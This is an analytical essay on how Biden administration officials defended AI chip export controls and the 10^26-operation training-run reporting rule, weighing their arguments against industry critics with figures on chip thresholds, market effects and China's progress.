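# How Biden administration officials defended AI compute thresholds and chip export controls

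## The officials, their rules and the "small yard, high fence" strategy

Between October 2022 and January 2025, the Biden administration restricted foreign sales of the specialized chips used to train and run AI. It also ordered American developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. Both policies were based on the observation that a leading AI model takes an enormous amount of computing to build, and that a government can measure computing and stop chips at a border far more easily than it can stop ideas from spreading. Critics in industry objected that the rules would make American companies lose their markets and their lead, while other critics thought the rules were much too weak.

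Most of the restrictions were export controls, rules that forbid sending a product or technology abroad or require a government license to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them.

Four officials publicly made much of the administration's case. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, set the strategy from the White House. Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, ran the department that includes BIS. Alan Estevez headed BIS from April 2022 as Under Secretary of Commerce, after 36 years at the Defense Department, where he had been the chief logistics official and the second-ranking weapons buyer. Arati Prabhakar directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and advised Biden on science, so she worked more on domestic AI policy than on chip exports. The other three worked closely together. In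 January 2025, at *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, Estevez recalled Sunday-afternoon calls with Raimondo and Sullivan about the fine details of a single parameter.

### The rules in order

- October 7, 2022: BIS released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain tools for making them. BIS kept the rule and amended it repeatedly.
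- October 17, 2023: BIS redefined which chips need a license and extended the requirement to more than 40 other countries. The Trump administration later let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell a previously restricted model, the H200.
- October 30, 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110, under which developers had to report any training run above 10^26 operations (an operation is one arithmetic step by a computer). President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.
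- December 2, 2024: BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking, because Chinese factories were producing advanced chips with older tools. These controls outlasted the administration.
- January 13, 2025: BIS issued the diffusion rule, which set conditions for exports of advanced AI chips to the whole world. It also covered some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Estevez maintained in 2026 that it was still on the books.

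### The security case

Sullivan announced the change of aim before any of these rules came out, in a speech on September 16, 2022 to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group concerned with technology and national security. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he described the older policy as a "sliding scale" under which the United States needed only to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. He said this policy was out of date and that the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as basic as advanced logic and memory chips. He expected about 80 percent of America's success to depend on a fifth of its technologies, and he counted computing among them. He also concluded from the sanctions on Russia, which had driven its military to use chips from dishwashers, that export controls could wear down an adversary's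 forces as well as deny it new technology.

The better-known phrase, "small yard, high fence," followed on October 12, five days after the first chip rule, in a speech the White House published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). Sullivan said think tanks and universities had used the phrase for years, and the administration was now putting the idea into practice. The yard would hold a narrow set of technologies in which the United States and its allies controlled a chokepoint. Controls on those technologies would be strict, and other trade would stay open. That day he justified the strategy by pointing to weapons and repression, naming weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance.

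Estevez, a former weapons buyer, defended the controls on military grounds. He told The Wire China in 2026 that American forces should never go into a fair fight, a principle the Pentagon calls "overmatch." He compared giving China the world's best chips to explaining to it how to build better radar. He said AI would speed up command and logistics and run autonomous weapons. At CSIS he added targeting, and warned that the next generation of models would help with cyberwarfare and biological development. He did not expect the controls to stop China from building such models, because its engineers were too good. He expected the controls to slow China down, and said the United States would have to use that time to speed up its own progress.

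Sullivan and Raimondo both argued that controls covering only some uses or companies in China would be hard to enforce. The same chips serve hospitals and missile designers. In mid-2025, Sullivan said on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast hosted by Nathan Labenz, that the United States would have no meaningful way to enforce a rule approving a chip for one purpose and not for another. He cited China's doctrine of civil-military fusion and its technology companies' deep ties to its armed forces. In a December 2023 speech, which Breaking Defense's *'Game on'* (2023) reported, Raimondo compared bans on individual companies to a game of whack-a-mole, since China could clone a banned firm.

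The staffing of BIS bears them out, though it also suggests that part of the problem lay in Washington. In October 2022 the bureau had one export control officer in Beijing, as Estevez acknowledged at a Washington think tank event, CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), though he stressed that this officer could draw on US intelligence and on allies. Raimondo complained a year later that the bureau's $200 million budget was the same as a decade before. With more money, the bureau could have checked more civilian buyers, but it would still have needed the Chinese government to let its inspectors in. BIS had just adopted a rule to penalize companies whose governments kept inspectors out.

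Estevez said that BIS considered what each major control was supposed to achieve, whether it was likely to work, whether BIS could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether it needed allies, and how the adversary would retaliate. He told The Wire China that the goal of the chip rules was to slow China's development of AI for military use.

The item about industry is slightly inconsistent with what Estevez had said in 2022. At CNAS he insisted that his bureau did not balance trade against national security. When Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked whether the rule might hurt China's economy more than its military, Estevez replied that security considerations would override that concern. By January 2025 he was describing a tightrope, and said that harming an American company enough to reduce the country's innovation would itself be a security risk.

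### How the chip line works

To turn "the most advanced chips" into law, BIS chose a measure it now calls total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each value the chip handles. A chip processes short values faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length puts both on one scale. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security, a chip's score is the highest product across all the bit lengths it supports. The measure counts only "dense" calculations, whereas Nvidia often advertises a speed twice as high, which its chips reach by skipping zeros.

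BIS set the limit at 4,800, just below the level of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip that performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (312 × 16 = 4,992).

In 2022 a chip also had to meet a second test before it needed a license. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The idea was reasonable. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and those chips must keep passing results to one another. But a company could now escape the rule by failing either test, and Nvidia chose the cheaper one to fail. It made the H800 for China, with the processing speed of its flagship H100 and slower links. Nvidia's published specifications for the server version of each chip give these results:

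| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Above the 2022 line? | Above the 2023 line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

So for a year Nvidia could legally sell China the H800, a chip with 3.3 times the processing performance of the supposed limit. CSET reports that BIS came to believe such chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. In January 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS told Estevez that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its highly competitive open model on H800s.

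The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in October 2023 that its new rule dropped the link test and kept the 4,800 limit. The rule also added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Newer designs fit more computing into less space, so density distinguishes a small modern chip from a large old one. CSET suggests that officials worried that buyers would make up for weaker chips by using more of them. A data center chip now needs a full license if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

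A band of chips below that level can go to China under an expedited license. According to Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, the band covers chips with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20, which Nvidia designed after the new rule came out, meets neither test. Its performance of 2,368 is 32 points too low for the first, and its density of about 2.9 is too low for the second.

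Estevez and Sullivan have both said the original test was flawed. "We realized we had the parameter wrong," Estevez said at CSIS. Hardly anyone on his team had made a semiconductor, and he learned what makes a good AI chip by talking to the companies that design them and the labs that use them. Sullivan said in a 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast (*Jake Sullivan*) that the link-speed criterion "didn't make sense" and that the administration was learning as it went. The 2022 rule did not meet one requirement on Estevez's own checklist, that a control be likely to achieve its aim.

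At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on December 2, 2023, Raimondo singled out Nvidia. She warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Martin (2023), in *'We cannot let China get these chips'*, noted that Nvidia had already responded to the October rule with three more chips for China. One of them, the H20, was still legal to sell there when the administration left office in January 2025.

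Raimondo may have been bluffing, but another of her remarks supports a more charitable reading. ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo on Permissible Sale of Nvidia's AI Chips to China* reports that she said Nvidia could sell China AI chips for commercial use, but not the most powerful ones, which would let China train frontier models. The H20 seems to fit that description, since it has 15 percent of the H100's processing performance. Estevez told The Wire China that he would not have allowed the sale of the H200 because it was "multiples better" than the threshold, and the figures in the table support that comparison.

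### How small was the yard?

Each revision broadened the controls. The 2022 chip rule applied to China and Macau. The 2023 rule added 43 countries, by CSET's count, and applied to companies headquartered in China wherever in the world they tried to buy. In the title of its account, CSET described the changes as "a bigger yard" and "a higher fence." The diffusion rule then covered the whole world and added model weights, which are not hardware. Sullivan conceded on ChinaTalk that "the yard could have been smaller than it is, I guess."

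Some of this growth fixed a gap in the original rule, because dropping the link test let BIS catch chips it had meant to catch from the start. Adding countries was partly a fix and partly an expansion. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS explained that it wanted to prevent the diversion of chips to China, and it promised to presume approval for most buyers in countries not under a US arms embargo. For those buyers, the change mostly meant new paperwork rather than refusal.

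At CSIS, Estevez answered the criticism that the controls kept expanding by saying that "the yard is really defined by the threat and the technology," and technology changes. ChatGPT did not exist when BIS wrote the 2022 rule, and BIS adjusted the controls again after Chinese factories found ways to make advanced chips without the best tools. This is a convincing explanation of why the boundary moved, but a weaker defense of the word "small," because a yard defined this way can grow to any size. Sullivan's September 2022 aim of the largest possible lead adds to the pressure to expand, since a country with that aim will always find something else to control.

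Labenz also pressed Sullivan on how the purpose of the controls had drifted. He said their defenders first wanted to keep chips out of advanced weapons, and later wanted to deny China frontier models. By 2025, he said, some analysts hoped only that the United States could run ten times as many AI "workers" as China. Labenz suggested that at that point the policy was denying ordinary Chinese people the general economic benefits of AI, and that they could fairly ask whether America was trying to take away their AI doctor.

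Sullivan replied that the purpose had always been to avoid giving a serious competitor an input that it could turn into a national security advantage, whether a chip went into a weapon or was used for a powerful general model. He denied wanting to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients and did not believe the controls would do so. But he conceded that large language models had changed the administration's view of "what exactly is inside the yard."

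The officials' own words show that Labenz had a point. In his October 2022 speech, Sullivan justified the chip rule with a list of military and surveillance systems and did not mention general AI models. In January 2025, Estevez said that the controls on chips and chipmaking equipment had "all been about" impeding China's ability to build large language models that could threaten the United States. He had already talked about AI chips at CNAS in October 2022, but alongside sensors, radar and precision guidance. The officials can say that general models turned out to be militarily important, but they cannot easily say that a control on general-purpose computing affects only a narrow set of uses.

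Many people wanted the controls to cover more technology. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that a technologist he respected objected only to the word "small" in "small yard, high fence." The man wanted to control everything, including the older "legacy" chips used in cars and appliances. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, thought the bigger missed opportunity was in chipmaking equipment, where sales to China had doubled and then doubled again. Washington negotiated with foreign toolmakers' governments when it could have blocked the companies' sales outright under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology or software.

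Sullivan first argued that China would retaliate hard if it were cut off altogether. In 2025 Trump put tariffs of 145 percent on Chinese goods, and China responded by restricting rare earths, the metals that much of modern manufacturing depends on, until the United States backed down. The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 had drawn no such reaction. The comparison gives his argument some support, but a tariff on nearly everything China sells is far more harmful to it than a ban on older chips would have been.

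A closer test came that fall, when the Trump administration announced that it would extend its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. This plainly enlarged the yard, and The Wire China notes that China widened its rare earth controls right afterward. Estevez had considered a similar rule but decided against it, partly because some of the subsidiaries were harmless and banning sales to them would hurt American and allied companies. He attributes China's rare earth controls to the tariffs, but the timing of the second round fits Sullivan's warning better.

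In the same answer, Sullivan admitted that negotiating with allies had let China obtain more chipmaking equipment than coercion would have. He thought strong-arming friends would do real, lasting harm that was worth avoiding, and added, "But I can't prove that." Estevez argued at CSIS that it may be unwise to impose the Foreign Direct Product Rule on a country that hosts American troops and probably lies within range of an adversary's missiles. Yet he also told The Wire China that some of the governments he dealt with would have been happier if Washington had invoked the rule, because then they could have blamed the Americans for the lost sales.

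## Do chip controls on China weaken American industry?

### Lost sales and research budgets

American companies also lost sales, which is the basis of the industry's main complaint. Chip companies use revenue from their current designs to develop the next ones. If Washington closes a large market, they have less to spend on research, and the competitors who take over their customers have more. A rule meant to protect America's lead could therefore shrink it. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, makes this case and recommends minimizing controls on chip sales to China.

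Sullivan cited Nvidia's growth as evidence that the controls had not weakened American industry. In The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, an interview from January 2026, he recalled that Nvidia had protested in 2022 that it would lose a lot of money. He said the company was worth less than $400 billion at the time and trillions three years later, with the controls in force throughout. He credited demand outside China, which he expected to keep growing for both American chip designers and toolmakers.

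This disproves any prediction that the controls would cripple Nvidia, but a share price can't show how much they cost the company. Measuring that would require comparing the real Nvidia with one that had also sold to China during the same boom. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first chip rule, and the rush to build data centers would have raised Nvidia's value with or without the controls. The cost also depends heavily on supply. If Nvidia could sell every chip its manufacturer could make, it replaced lost sales in China with sales elsewhere and the controls cost it little, but if it had chips to spare, it lost that revenue.

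The Chinese market is not trivial. Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of data center products in the quarter ending October 25, 2026, while Washington was licensing some sales and Beijing was restricting them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Sullivan suggested to The Verge that Nvidia is eager to sell there because Google and Amazon now design their own AI chips, so it can't count on its biggest customers elsewhere.

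Nvidia is also an unusually lucky example. The best measurements for ordinary suppliers come from *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). They identified every Chinese organization added to three US trade blacklists, including the Entity List, and used supply chain data to find the American companies that had been selling to them. They compared those suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry.

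The share prices of affected suppliers fell about 2.5 percent more than expected from general market movements. This part of the study covered 156 suppliers and 250 blacklisting events between 2010 and 2022. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion. Revenue, profits and employment also fell relative to similar companies, and banks lent less. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. This counts against Sullivan's expectation that the rest of the world would make up for China.

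But critics have applied these figures too broadly. *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, from CEPA, another Washington think tank, presents the $130 billion as the cost of "the new controls," but the study covered 12 years of blacklistings of individual customers, not the October 2022 chip rule. A fall in market value also reflects investors' forecasts, not a measured cut in research spending. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in capital spending, and research spending isn't among their headline results. So there is good evidence that controls cost suppliers money, but this study leaves open whether the suppliers innovated less.

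When The Wire China put the revenue argument to Estevez in 2026, he answered with a slogan from Raimondo, "Democracy is good for business." His other remarks take the critics more seriously. He had already conceded that damage to American innovation is itself a security risk, and in 2026 he added that blocking harmless sales could work against national security by depriving companies of revenue. Having accepted that, he has to do some of the balancing he ruled out in 2022, and his disagreement with industry is about how large the damage is. Crosignani and colleagues noted that nobody had systematically weighed such losses against the security gains.

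### China's push for self-sufficiency

A Chinese internet company that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little commercial reason to settle for Huawei's. Critics say the controls changed this by giving Chinese chipmakers rich customers, whose orders pay for research and whose complaints help engineers fix the product. Some evidence points to the same process in other technologies. Crosignani and colleagues found that blacklisted Chinese companies replaced American suppliers partly with Chinese ones, and CEPA cites research finding that controls between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce more high-quality innovations.

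Estevez replies that China had already decided to build its own chip industry. Its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, dates from 2015, seven years before the chip rule. At CSIS he said the intelligence he read confirmed that China was already doing this and that nothing the United States did was speeding it up. The moderator, Gregory Allen, added that China had done the same in electric cars, where there were no American export controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) agrees that the policy long predates the restrictions on AI chips.

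China was pursuing chip self-sufficiency by 2015, before the controls, but it may have pursued it much harder after 2022. Estevez partly conceded this when he said that the controls probably irked Chinese leaders and reminded them that they were lucky to have started. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* notes that in May 2024 China announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund, its third in a decade. The earlier rounds support Estevez, but the third could be either a continuation of that effort or a response to the controls.

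Comparing China's progress in AI chips and legacy chips would give better evidence. China wanted to make both, but the United States left legacy chips mostly uncontrolled. If Chinese companies suddenly sped up in AI chips after 2022 but not in legacy chips, the controls would be the likely cause. It would also help to know when companies such as Alibaba moved their orders to Huawei, and whether they did so because they couldn't get Nvidia's chips or because Beijing told them to.

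The controls also hinder China's efforts to make its own chipmaking tools. Estevez pointed out that BIS had put 120 Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List to deny them the parts they needed to copy foreign machines. The controls may therefore have made China try harder but get less for its effort. Whether they have sped up China's progress overall is an empirical question that can't be settled by pointing to a plan from 2015.

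### Keeping China dependent

Many opponents of the controls want to beat China as much as Sullivan does. They argue that if China runs on American chips, American companies can profit from it and Washington can influence it, but if China is forced off them, it will build a rival industry and export its products. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country," according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

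Estevez calls this argument "specious." He told The Wire China that China's playbook is to learn a technology, undercut the market and then own it, so China would depend on American chips only until it could do without them. He also said that if a Chinese model runs on American chips, "it's a Chinese stack at that point." A stack is the whole set of hardware and software that an AI service needs.

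Sullivan gave Tesla as an example, telling The Verge that the company had hoped for a foothold among a billion customers, but that Chinese competitors used its presence to learn, steal or simply compete until they overtook it. The comparison with Nvidia is imperfect because Tesla builds cars in China, where local suppliers and workers could learn from it. Nvidia's chips arrive finished from a factory in Taiwan, and a customer learns much less from using a chip than from helping to make one. Tesla is better evidence for the narrower point that Beijing decides how secure a foreign company's place in the Chinese market is.

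In December 2025, Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the following month his administration began to consider license applications case by case. The government would collect a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Trump's team hoped that Nvidia would draw demand away from Chinese chipmakers and deprive them of revenue.

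Sullivan told the New York Times that the decision to allow H200 sales to China was "nuts." In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he said the chip belonged among the technologies the US restricts, and that selling it amounted to solving China's biggest AI problem, its shortage of computing power. He also warned in The Verge that Alibaba and Tencent could now use American chips to build data centers abroad and sell Chinese models to the world. Estevez objected that the chip was far above the line BIS had drawn.

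Beijing wanted few, if any, of the H200 chips. Within a week of Trump's announcement, Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) quoted David Sacks, the White House official who had backed the sales, as saying "They're rejecting our chips." *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that very few had reached China or Hong Kong. AsiaOne reports that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

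On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping its licensed chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Technopolis News notes that Washington had issued new export rules the day before, so Beijing's restrictions may not fully explain the halt.

This weakens the dependence argument, which assumes that the Chinese government is willing to depend on American chips. It also gives Estevez some support on self-sufficiency, since Beijing kept pursuing it after Washington loosened the controls. But the loosening came after three years of controls, when Chinese officials had good reason to think that Washington might cut them off again. They might have behaved differently if it had never done so.

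Sullivan's fears came only partly true, since mainland China received far fewer chips than he expected. But James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Chinese buyers had licenses for perhaps 100,000 chips each and had to keep most of them outside the mainland. That arrangement is similar to the overseas data centers Sullivan warned about.

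Chinese companies still want Nvidia's products. A Reuters review, *Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI* (2026), found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects designed around restricted Nvidia chips. The total includes buildings, power systems and work at the planning stage, so it is better evidence of demand than of chips in use. But it suggests that years of controls had not ended China's dependence on Nvidia, which opponents of the controls wanted to preserve.

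### Allied competitors

American toolmakers object more specifically that if Washington stops them from selling a machine to China and a Dutch or Japanese company sells a similar one, they lose the sale and nobody is safer. Estevez accepted this argument in October 2022, when he told CNAS that there was no use in blocking an American product that was available everywhere.

He answered then that the danger lay in the future. Only American companies made the 11 or so types of tool covered by the new rule. Foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron might develop their own versions, but he expected a multilateral deal before they did, and "in the near term." Toolmakers had told him they could accept controls that applied equally to their competitors.

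In 2026 Estevez told The Wire China that the negotiations had achieved "close to parity," although American companies were at some disadvantage in places. His interviewer noted one such disadvantage, that American companies may not service advanced chipmaking machinery in China, while Dutch and Japanese controls allow it. Estevez replied that it mattered more to stop major repairs, which the allies had helped to restrict, and that the Chinese could do routine servicing themselves.

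That is a reasonable answer about security, but it makes the American rule look worse. If Chinese technicians can do the routine work themselves, keeping American technicians away protects very little and gives the service contracts to the Americans' competitors.

Crosignani and colleagues found signs that the same problem existed before 2022. When the United States blacklisted a Chinese company, that company's suppliers outside the United States earned more revenue. They give the example of ASML, which sold more machines to blacklisted Chinese companies until the Dutch government, under American pressure, restricted its exports several years later.

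The administration could have used the Foreign Direct Product Rule to compel allies to cooperate, and Sullivan isn't certain it was right to hold back. "I think about that sometimes," he told ChinaTalk. He recalled no major internal fight over the decision, only a general preference for negotiating with allies over coercing them. He also thought the administration could have limited the damage in other ways, since slow timelines had let companies stockpile equipment. Estevez is more firmly opposed to using the rule this way. He opposes the Match Act, a bill in Congress that would apply it to chipmaking equipment, because a blanket order would leave American negotiators with nothing to bargain over.

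American toolmakers and advocates of tighter controls, usually at odds, would both have gained if Washington had bound its allies to the controls sooner. The administration put its alliances first. That may well have been the right choice, but it hurt American toolmakers and weakened the controls.

### Have the controls slowed China down?

These costs would be easier to defend if the controls had clearly held China back. Raimondo seemed to call that hopeless in December 2024, a month before she left office, when she told the Wall Street Journal, "Trying to hold back China is a fool's errand."

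Estevez has explained the remark twice. At CSIS in January 2025, he said that Raimondo had been stressing how much the money for domestic chipmaking mattered to national security, and had not meant that BIS's work was worthless. He added that nobody had fought harder than she had for the bureau's resources. In 2026, he told The Wire China that she believed, as he did, that the controls had a time limit, because there is no point in keeping them once China can make something as good.

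The explanations are compatible, but the second is a bigger concession. If the controls only delay China, their value depends on how fast American companies advance in the meantime, so any research money lost to the controls matters a great deal. The second explanation is also hard to reconcile with the hope of keeping the largest possible lead.

Allen and Sullivan both cite the head of DeepSeek as evidence that the controls hurt China. He has said that his main problem is access to chips, not money or staff. His statement is credible because it contradicts Beijing's preferred message that the controls are useless. Sullivan also argues that China wants the controls gone "because they are effective." That doesn't follow, because a government can resent a rule that costs it money even if the rule fails in its purpose.

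DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for either side. The company trained its well-known model on H800s, chips that the faulty 2022 rule let through, so the model offers little evidence of what a Chinese company can do under effective controls. Sullivan told The Verge that the model's release had, in a way, strengthened the case for tighter controls.

Chinese chip factories seemed to be struggling badly in late 2024. Allen had heard from someone in touch with Huawei's suppliers that SMIC, the company's main chip manufacturer, was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month for advanced chips. (A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory prints many chips at once.) Reportedly, only about 20 percent of the chips worked. Allen concluded that the alternative to American AI chips was no AI chips at all. These numbers are secondhand and two years old, and Allen's conclusion has not held up, since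 James reported in August 2026 that domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market.

Market share is a poor measure of chip quality when Washington and Beijing are both keeping the best foreign chips out of China. Estevez maintains that China still cannot make comparable chips and has to link together more of the weaker ones, which costs more and uses more electricity. Huawei said in April 2026 that its chips could run DeepSeek's latest model. Estevez replied that running a finished model is easier than training one. Some reports suggest that DeepSeek trained the model on restricted Nvidia chips.

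An interviewer at The Wire China told Estevez in 2026 that Chinese AI companies were by some measures level with their American rivals, and that even if the gap had widened recently, they were not years behind. If so, the policy has produced only a small lead, though it aimed for the largest possible one.

Estevez says he never expected a huge gap. Sullivan prefers to compare computing power. He told The Wire China that the difference between the two sides was "night and day," though he admitted that the story of how this turns into an advantage in AI is "yet to be fully written." He has a point, since a country short of chips might train one model with excellent test scores and still be unable to serve it to hundreds of millions of people. Chinese companies might also be level with the Americans, or ahead, if they had been free to buy every chip they wanted, but nobody knows.

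Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also explain why the gap is so small. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying its models this way.

If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, the narrow gap is weak evidence against the chip controls themselves, because Chinese companies would be further behind without American models to copy. In that case, they can also get part of the benefit of American computing power over the internet, without importing chips. A company that learns mainly from a stronger model will find it hard to overtake that model, but it could stay close behind for as long as American companies let it query their products.

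## Does reporting models above 10^26 operations hold back innovation?

At home, the administration also used computing power to decide which companies to monitor, but it only required them to provide information. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training and its security, say who held the model weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous behavior out of a model. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

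The reporting requirement made developers disclose models above 10^26 operations but gave the government no power to stop a training run or block a release. It was based on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for the national defense.

In January 2024, BIS sent a first mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September, it proposed regular reporting in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that it had carried out or planned to start within six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven more for any follow-up. BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds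 for models and clusters, and estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

### How much computing is 10^26 operations?

The threshold counts the total operations used to train a model, however long training takes. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. A reasonable assumption for a large training run is that it reaches 40 percent of its top speed. It then performs 989 trillion × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, for example 30,000 H100s running for 98 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run costs about $140 million.

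| Operations | Where the line appears | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days | Rent at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Executive Order 14110, biological models | 100 | $140,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 10,000 | $14 million |
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110, all other models | 100,000 | $140 million |

The 333 hours of paperwork are trivial next to a bill of $140 million. That comparison doesn't apply to the threshold for biological models, which a university lab or a small startup could cross. BIS planned to cover those models in a separate survey, so its estimate of the burden on large technology companies is of little use in judging the burden of reporting them.

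The companies that would have filed the main reports had modest complaints. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock noted in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that Anthropic wanted to report twice a year instead of quarterly and have more time to answer. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only standardized questions about national security. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself, and both had already promised to share similar information voluntarily.

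### How officials defended the reports

Raimondo and Estevez presented the reports as a way to keep the government informed. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Raimondo said they would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology." Estevez said they would build on the bureau's long history of surveying the defense industry. According to the proposal, arms makers were starting to build AI into aircraft, sensors and security software, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or disable them. The government might even find that it had to stimulate the development of more models, and on this account the reports would help American industry compete.

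In July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order, Prabhakar defended AI regulation in general rather than any specific threshold. According to Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages*, she compared regulation to "having brakes on a car" and said that, designed well, it "actually lets you go faster." She also expected AI to reach its full power only once people trusted it.

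In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (December 2024), Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, compared AI to early railroads. He said railroads had many accidents until the companies and the government agreed on safety standards, after which trains crashed less and ran faster. He called the administration's approach to AI a light touch.

The comparisons are plausible, but they prove less than Prabhakar and Buchanan wanted. Brakes and railroad standards change how a machine behaves, whereas a report to BIS makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. The order was also in force for less than 15 months, which is too short to show that reporting sped up American AI, and critics can't point to a model that it delayed either.

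In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan also traced the administration's attention to computing to the "scaling laws" published in 2020 by researchers who later founded Anthropic. The researchers found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as its developer uses more computing. Error was roughly proportional to computing raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the computing cut it by about 11 percent. The benefit was predictable enough that a government could treat a very large training run as a sign that a more capable model was coming. This supports counting operations, but it isn't a reason to choose 10^26 in particular, because the curve has no jump there.

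### Did Biden stretch a wartime law?

Critics of the order also questioned its legal basis. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, told BIS that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law that the government should not use in ordinary times for purposes unrelated to making military equipment. Bullock quotes an earlier objection from President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that peacetime surveys under the act would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" in business. Most past surveys had been one-off studies of a single industry, while BIS now wanted reports indefinitely and could ask about almost anything.

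Bullock thinks the critics' policy argument was reasonable but their legal argument was weak. Congress has widened the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" to include critical infrastructure and energy, and presidents of both parties have used the act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

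Buchanan's comments did help the critics' case. In June 2024 he told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that the order relied on wartime powers to check that companies were "actually doing the safety tests." He expected BIS's questions to follow guidance from the government's new AI Safety Institute and to influence how companies ran their tests. In the same answer he said, correctly, that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop." But officials expected the survey to change companies' behavior, which made it more than a survey of the defense industry, and Estevez's description left this out.

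The legal basis also mattered because an executive order is much easier to undo than an act of Congress. Bullock predicted that the reports would continue unless the next administration changed course, which it did. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule.

### Is computing a good measure of danger?

ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asking what would happen if 10^26 operations was "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer," and complaining about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do." This criticism doesn't fit the executive order, because a company with such a model would have had to tell BIS about it but could have kept using it.

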